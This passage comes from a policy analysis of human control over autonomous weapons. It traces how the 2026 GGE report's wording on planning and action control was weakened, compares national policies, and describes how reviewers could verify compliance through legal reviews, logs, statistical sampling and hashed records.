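Limits also make the supervisor's task easier, because the supervisor has an obvious reason to intervene when a weapon is about to exceed one. Without limits, the supervisor has to judge every attack from scratch, usually in seconds.

Supervision can justify somewhat looser limits on time and area, because these limits exist partly to stop people from relying on old information. If a drone watches the area continuously and an operator can shrink the boundary or end the mission, a six-hour search may be no riskier than a half-hour search without observation. Supervision is a poorer substitute for limits on targets, because an operator who sees a lorry on a screen may be no better than the weapon at distinguishing soldiers from farmers inside it.

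Any such allowance should end when the operator loses contact with the weapon. For example, an order could permit a six-hour search while the operator has a working link and a current picture of the area, but require the weapon to stop attacking within a minute of the operator losing either.

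## What current rules require and how compliance can be checked

No treaty obliges a commander to write such an order. IHL applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon, but apart from the rules on mines, it has no rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. The closest states have come to agreeing on such rules is the GGE's report of September 2026, which is not binding. Control therefore depends largely on what each state requires of its own forces and on whether anyone checks that they comply.

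### From the December draft to the final report

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye cited paragraph numbers from the report a few hours before the Group adopted it. Those numbers indicate that the measures for exercising control are in paragraph 36 and legal reviews are in paragraph 37. Paragraph 36 is based on five measures in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS. The table sorts these measures into planning control and action control and shows what had happened to each by September.

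| Measure in December 2025 | Kind of control | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which humans assess legal obligations with due regard for ethics | Mostly planning control | The chair split it in two, and the reference to ethics disappeared |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Planning control | The chair took out the number of engagements |
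| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Protects planning control | The test became whether a change is "material" |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" automatic self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Action control (deactivation) or planning control (the automatic mechanisms) | The chair mentioned no change to it when he presented his draft of 3 September |
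| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Planning control | No longer a separate measure by July |

Only the measure on deactivation clearly concerns action control, and its "and/or" wording lets a state meet it with a self-destruct timer. None of the five measures expressly requires anyone to watch the weapon or be able to stop a particular attack. A force could have followed the whole December list and still left a munition unsupervised from launch to impact. The American proposal on monitoring and intervening where feasible would have partly filled this gap, but the chair did not mention adding it when he went through his revised draft.

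The name of the requirement also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgement" in the final report. Israel had asked for a similar change. According to the United Nations transcript, it thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a human would have to control the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is called human, a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway regarded the reversed word order as a major concession but would accept it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control.

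The United Kingdom defended the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. Pakistan answered that humans also draw the boundary, set the time limit and choose the target profile. These positions are compatible as long as people set the limits that a machine enforces. Pakistan's worry would be more serious if the phrase stood alone. Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the chair's text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch also reads the final report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

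### What else the Group removed

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer refers to design and development. In December, states had provisionally agreed that they must take the prohibitions and measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons. The omission weakens action control more than planning control, because a commander can shorten a time limit on the morning of an attack but cannot add a missing data link.

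References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were absent from the December draft but appeared in the July 2026 draft, where they applied to how the weapons operate and function. The ICRC welcomed them. In September, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", because no weapon is perfectly predictable. On 3 September the chair said he had clarified what the concepts meant, since some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in IHL. The report that the Group adopted the next day did not include the references.

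The report still deals with understanding, but its wording is much easier to satisfy than that of the December draft, which asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the chair said the final requirement was that the use and effects of these weapons "can be understood". He had explained the change by saying, correctly, that understanding is difficult to ensure. Under the new wording, it is enough that the manufacturer's engineers could explain how the recogniser confuses vans with army lorries, even if the commander who launches the weapon has never asked them.

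The scope of the text is less clear. Human Rights Watch says it was narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone, whereas the chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had interpreted similar American wording as including human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The difference could matter for a weapon that an occupying army uses at a checkpoint, where soldiers may be acting more like police.

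### What "must", "should" and "can include" do

On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, because delegations could not agree on which verb to use. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked making existing obligations look like advice. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that transferred weapons end up with other parties.

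Other paragraphs kept "must", and Türkiye's statement lists paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples. In the July draft, paragraph 32 prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The change of verb appears to have strengthened the language on legal reviews, because the December draft said only that states "should" conduct them.

But Türkiye made its consent conditional on reading "must" as a reminder of obligations a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the word gives it no obligations beyond those it already has under other law. It also did not accept that these paragraphs reflect customary law, and said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. It does not want the text to become a step towards a binding instrument.

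Paragraph 36 is not among Türkiye's examples of "must", and states disagreed most about how firmly it should require its measures. Under the December wording, states "should" ensure them. By 1 September the chair had an opening sentence that, in Norway's view, made them neither mandatory nor optional. Israel wanted it to say that measures "can include, where appropriate, the following", which would have turned the list into examples, and Canada also opposed a cumulative list. Bangladesh complained that the chair's wording already risked making essential safeguards optional. Pakistan would have preferred a mandatory list, but asked delegations at least not to make it a list to choose from.

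The ICRC considers every measure on the list necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It pointed out that two of the measures already contain the word "can". There, "can" means that people have an ability, such as deactivating a weapon, whether or not they use it, while Israel's proposal that the measures "can include" deactivation would let a state leave that ability out.

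Suppose a state buys a munition that attacks only military radars but has no time limit, stop command or self-destruct mechanism. On the ICRC's reading, the munition does not meet the list, however well it recognises radars. On Israel's reading, the state may choose the measures that suit its weapon, and the question is whether each attack complies with IHL. The ICRC has the better case on policy, because a list from which users may drop any item gives them little guidance and a reviewer nothing to check against. But its reading is doubtful as a description of what states accepted, because delegations with opposite readings all allowed the report to be adopted. No court or committee is charged with choosing between the readings.

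### The legal position after the Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states favoured negotiating a binding instrument and 70 of them were CCW members, about 55% of the 128 parties the chair mentioned.

In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC counts 163 states in support of that call, about 84% of the UN's members. The resolution carries political weight but is not binding, and a General Assembly majority cannot overrule a single state's objection in the Geneva talks.

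At the Review Conference in November, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), while at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Under the compromise reached early on 21 November, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, with a binding protocol as one option. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

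Until states agree on something else, a force does not break the law merely by ignoring paragraph 36, but the same conduct may break another rule. For example, no rule requires a time limit on a weapon's operation, but a commander who launches a weapon without one may well violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise have some influence on states that don't join, but if hardly any major military powers joined, many of these weapons would remain without binding limits.

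### National policies

American forces follow the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Sari cites the version of 25 January 2023 as the one in force, and in May 2026 the Lieber Institute still described it as the foundation of the American approach. The directive's main standard is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon, its surroundings, the mission and the particular function. The Lieber Institute suggests that a system defending against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

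The article also says that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them. This seems to overstate the requirement, because the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon and does not rule out others that nobody can override after launch.

The directive is more definite about what must happen before a weapon is fielded. Developers must verify and validate the weapon and test it realistically in relevant environments, and lawyers must review it under the department's separate law-of-war programme. These requirements particularly support planning control, because commanders cannot set sensible limits for a weapon if nobody has measured its weaknesses.

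The directive binds American forces, but the department that issued it can change it. The Lieber Institute describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred instead to existing policy on human control. Depending on its exact terms, such an agreement may give less protection if the department later loosens the policy.

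France's rule sounds stricter. According to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, it bans lethal autonomous weapons and permits only "partially autonomous" ones, over which a commander exercises "appropriate control". A French admiral said the extent of this control depends on how critical the system is and where forces use it. France and the United States both rely on the word "appropriate", and how strict the French rule is depends largely on where France draws the line between partial and full autonomy. If France calls a weapon partially autonomous because a commander has chosen the type of target and the area, the GGE would still count that weapon as autonomous.

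Outsiders know less about Chinese practice. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China professes a commitment to human control, but its lack of transparency leaves wide room for interpretation.

### What a reviewer would examine

A reviewer might be a military lawyer, an inspector or an official outside the chain of command, such as the Dutch prosecutors who receive reports on each use of force. The review should begin with the purchase, because there is no point in asking why an operator failed to use a stop command if the contract did not require one. A SIPRI event held during the GGE's March session, listed by UNODA, dealt with procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact.

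Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A useful legal review of an autonomous weapon would therefore specify the conditions under which its use is lawful. For example, reviewers might find that the weapon is lawful against warships in open water but not in a harbour, and only with a working link if the search lasts longer than ten minutes. These conditions can then be compared with the orders for each mission.

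Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the GGE that some parties have no review procedures, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones. Software makes it harder to tell when a review is out of date. The United Kingdom proposed a new review whenever a modification has a "material impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. To apply this standard, a reviewer would need a list of the software versions forces have used and the results of rerunning the old tests on each new version.

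If a recogniser examines 300 civilian vehicles without wrongly flagging one, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that its false-flag rate is below about 1%, because a recogniser with a 1% rate would pass this test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The recogniser in the invented town needed a rate of 0.01% to match the road near the base. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 vehicles without an error. Even then, the result would hold only if the test vehicles resembled those in the town and the errors were independent.

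Delegations disagreed about how realistic tests must be. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Mexico and Australia also wanted the text to call for realistic simulations. The United Kingdom thought simulations were not always necessary, because a force can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means. This is reasonable for a gun that fires at missiles over the sea, because live trials come close to real use. But a force cannot hold a live trial in an inhabited town, so without a good simulation it usually has to guess how the weapon will perform there.

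Training records show who was qualified to operate the weapon, but hours of instruction are weak evidence that an operator can catch an error. A reviewer should check that the people on duty and their superiors had trained on the software version installed that day, practised with wrong classifications, and stopped an attack in at least one exercise. The British delegation wanted training to extend across the whole chain of command. This makes sense because the officer who sets a search area needs to know the weapon's weaknesses as much as the operator does.

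The mission order contains the limits: the target profile, the boundary, the time limit, any cap on engagements and the conditions for calling off the attack. It should also record who approved them and when someone last observed the area. A reviewer has to compare the order with the settings that the crew loaded into the weapon, since a mistyped coordinate would make the weapon's boundary differ from the approved one. The reviewer also has to check the time of the approval, because an order that a headquarters wrote after the strike is not evidence of planning control.

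Logs of alerts and interventions are the main evidence about action control. The following invented entries describe four wrongful attacks, each of which became irreversible after 20 seconds.

| Attack | Operator opens the alert | Operator sends a stop command | Weapon receives it | What the reviewer should look into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 s | 27 s | 28 s | Whether the operator had too many weapons to supervise |
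| 2 | 3 s | 12 s | 26 s | The radio link |
| 3 | 3 s | Never | – | What the screen showed, and what the operator made of it |
| 4 | Never | Never | – | Whether the alert appeared at all |

All four attacks went ahead, but for different reasons, and more training would not address the cause of the second. The third is the hardest to assess because the operator may have studied the target and misjudged it, or may have stopped looking after about a second. Only a recording of the display and an interview can help distinguish these possibilities. A log with no interventions is similarly ambiguous unless staff have found out what the weapon hit.

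Reviewers may not have time to examine every attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in an article carried by Gulf News, that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. If each review took half an hour, one day's attacks would occupy about 63 reviewers for eight hours. Checking a random sample is more practical. If 5% of attacks had a serious flaw, a sample of 60 would include at least one flawed attack about 95% of the time. The sample must be random because a unit that chooses which attacks to submit can leave out the bad ones.

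Many of those targets probably came from people working with recommendation software, which the talks in Geneva do not cover. Rickli criticised the agenda as too narrow for this reason. The same records would be useful for such software, since time stamps could settle the dispute about whether Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds.

The United Kingdom told the GGE that engineers call a system "traceable" when people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind its output. Reviewers need logs largely for this purpose, so deleting traceability removed the most obvious basis for expecting states to keep logs. The December draft also asked for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. The chair later cut the paragraph to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

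Some weapons leave hardly any record of an attack. When a Harpy strikes, it destroys whatever its onboard computer stored. If the munition had no data link, investigators have the mission order and the crater, but they do not know which signal it matched or when it began its dive. If nobody can supervise a munition in flight, then probably nobody can properly review its strike afterward, unless designers give it a recorder that survives the impact or a transmitter that sends its data before impact.

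### What other states could verify

Other states can see very little of this evidence. They may establish where and when a strike took place and recover parts of the weapon, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. Inspecting weapons in storage would not be enough either. A software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so an inspector's finding might be out of date within hours.

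Legal reviews are the easiest place to start checking compliance. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom considered this the most valuable part of the provision because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply. Such an exchange can show that a state has a procedure, employs qualified people and asks sensible questions, but not what they concluded about a particular weapon or whether commanders respected the conditions.

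Tests and training allow a little more outside checking. Allies could observe trials or take part in exercises where operators have to stop wrongful attacks. States that do not trust one another could work through the same fictional case and compare the limits they would set. The UN's disarmament research institute already has suitable material from four workshops it held during the September session, in which delegates applied IHL to scenarios for autonomous weapons. None of this proves how a force behaves in war, but if a state could not explain its time limit in a fictional case, others would have good reason to doubt its practice.

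Mission limits and logs are the best evidence of compliance, but states have the strongest reasons to keep them secret, because an enemy who learned the limits could exploit them. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the GGE's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

A military force could use cryptography to preserve evidence without revealing it at once. After each attack, it would run the mission order and the log through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, and the code does not reveal the contents. The force would deposit the code with a neutral body and keep the files. If a court or commission of inquiry asked for the files years later, it could recompute the code and check whether anyone had altered them since the deposit.

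This would not prove that the log was accurate when it was written, or that the force had deposited a code for every attack. Serial numbers would help reveal omissions, since a missing number would need an explanation, and investigators could compare the log with satellite images and witness accounts. The method also depends on states agreeing to let somebody eventually see the files, and they are far from agreeing to that. In November, procedural disagreements prevented the Review Conference from even reviewing how states had implemented the CCW's existing rules.
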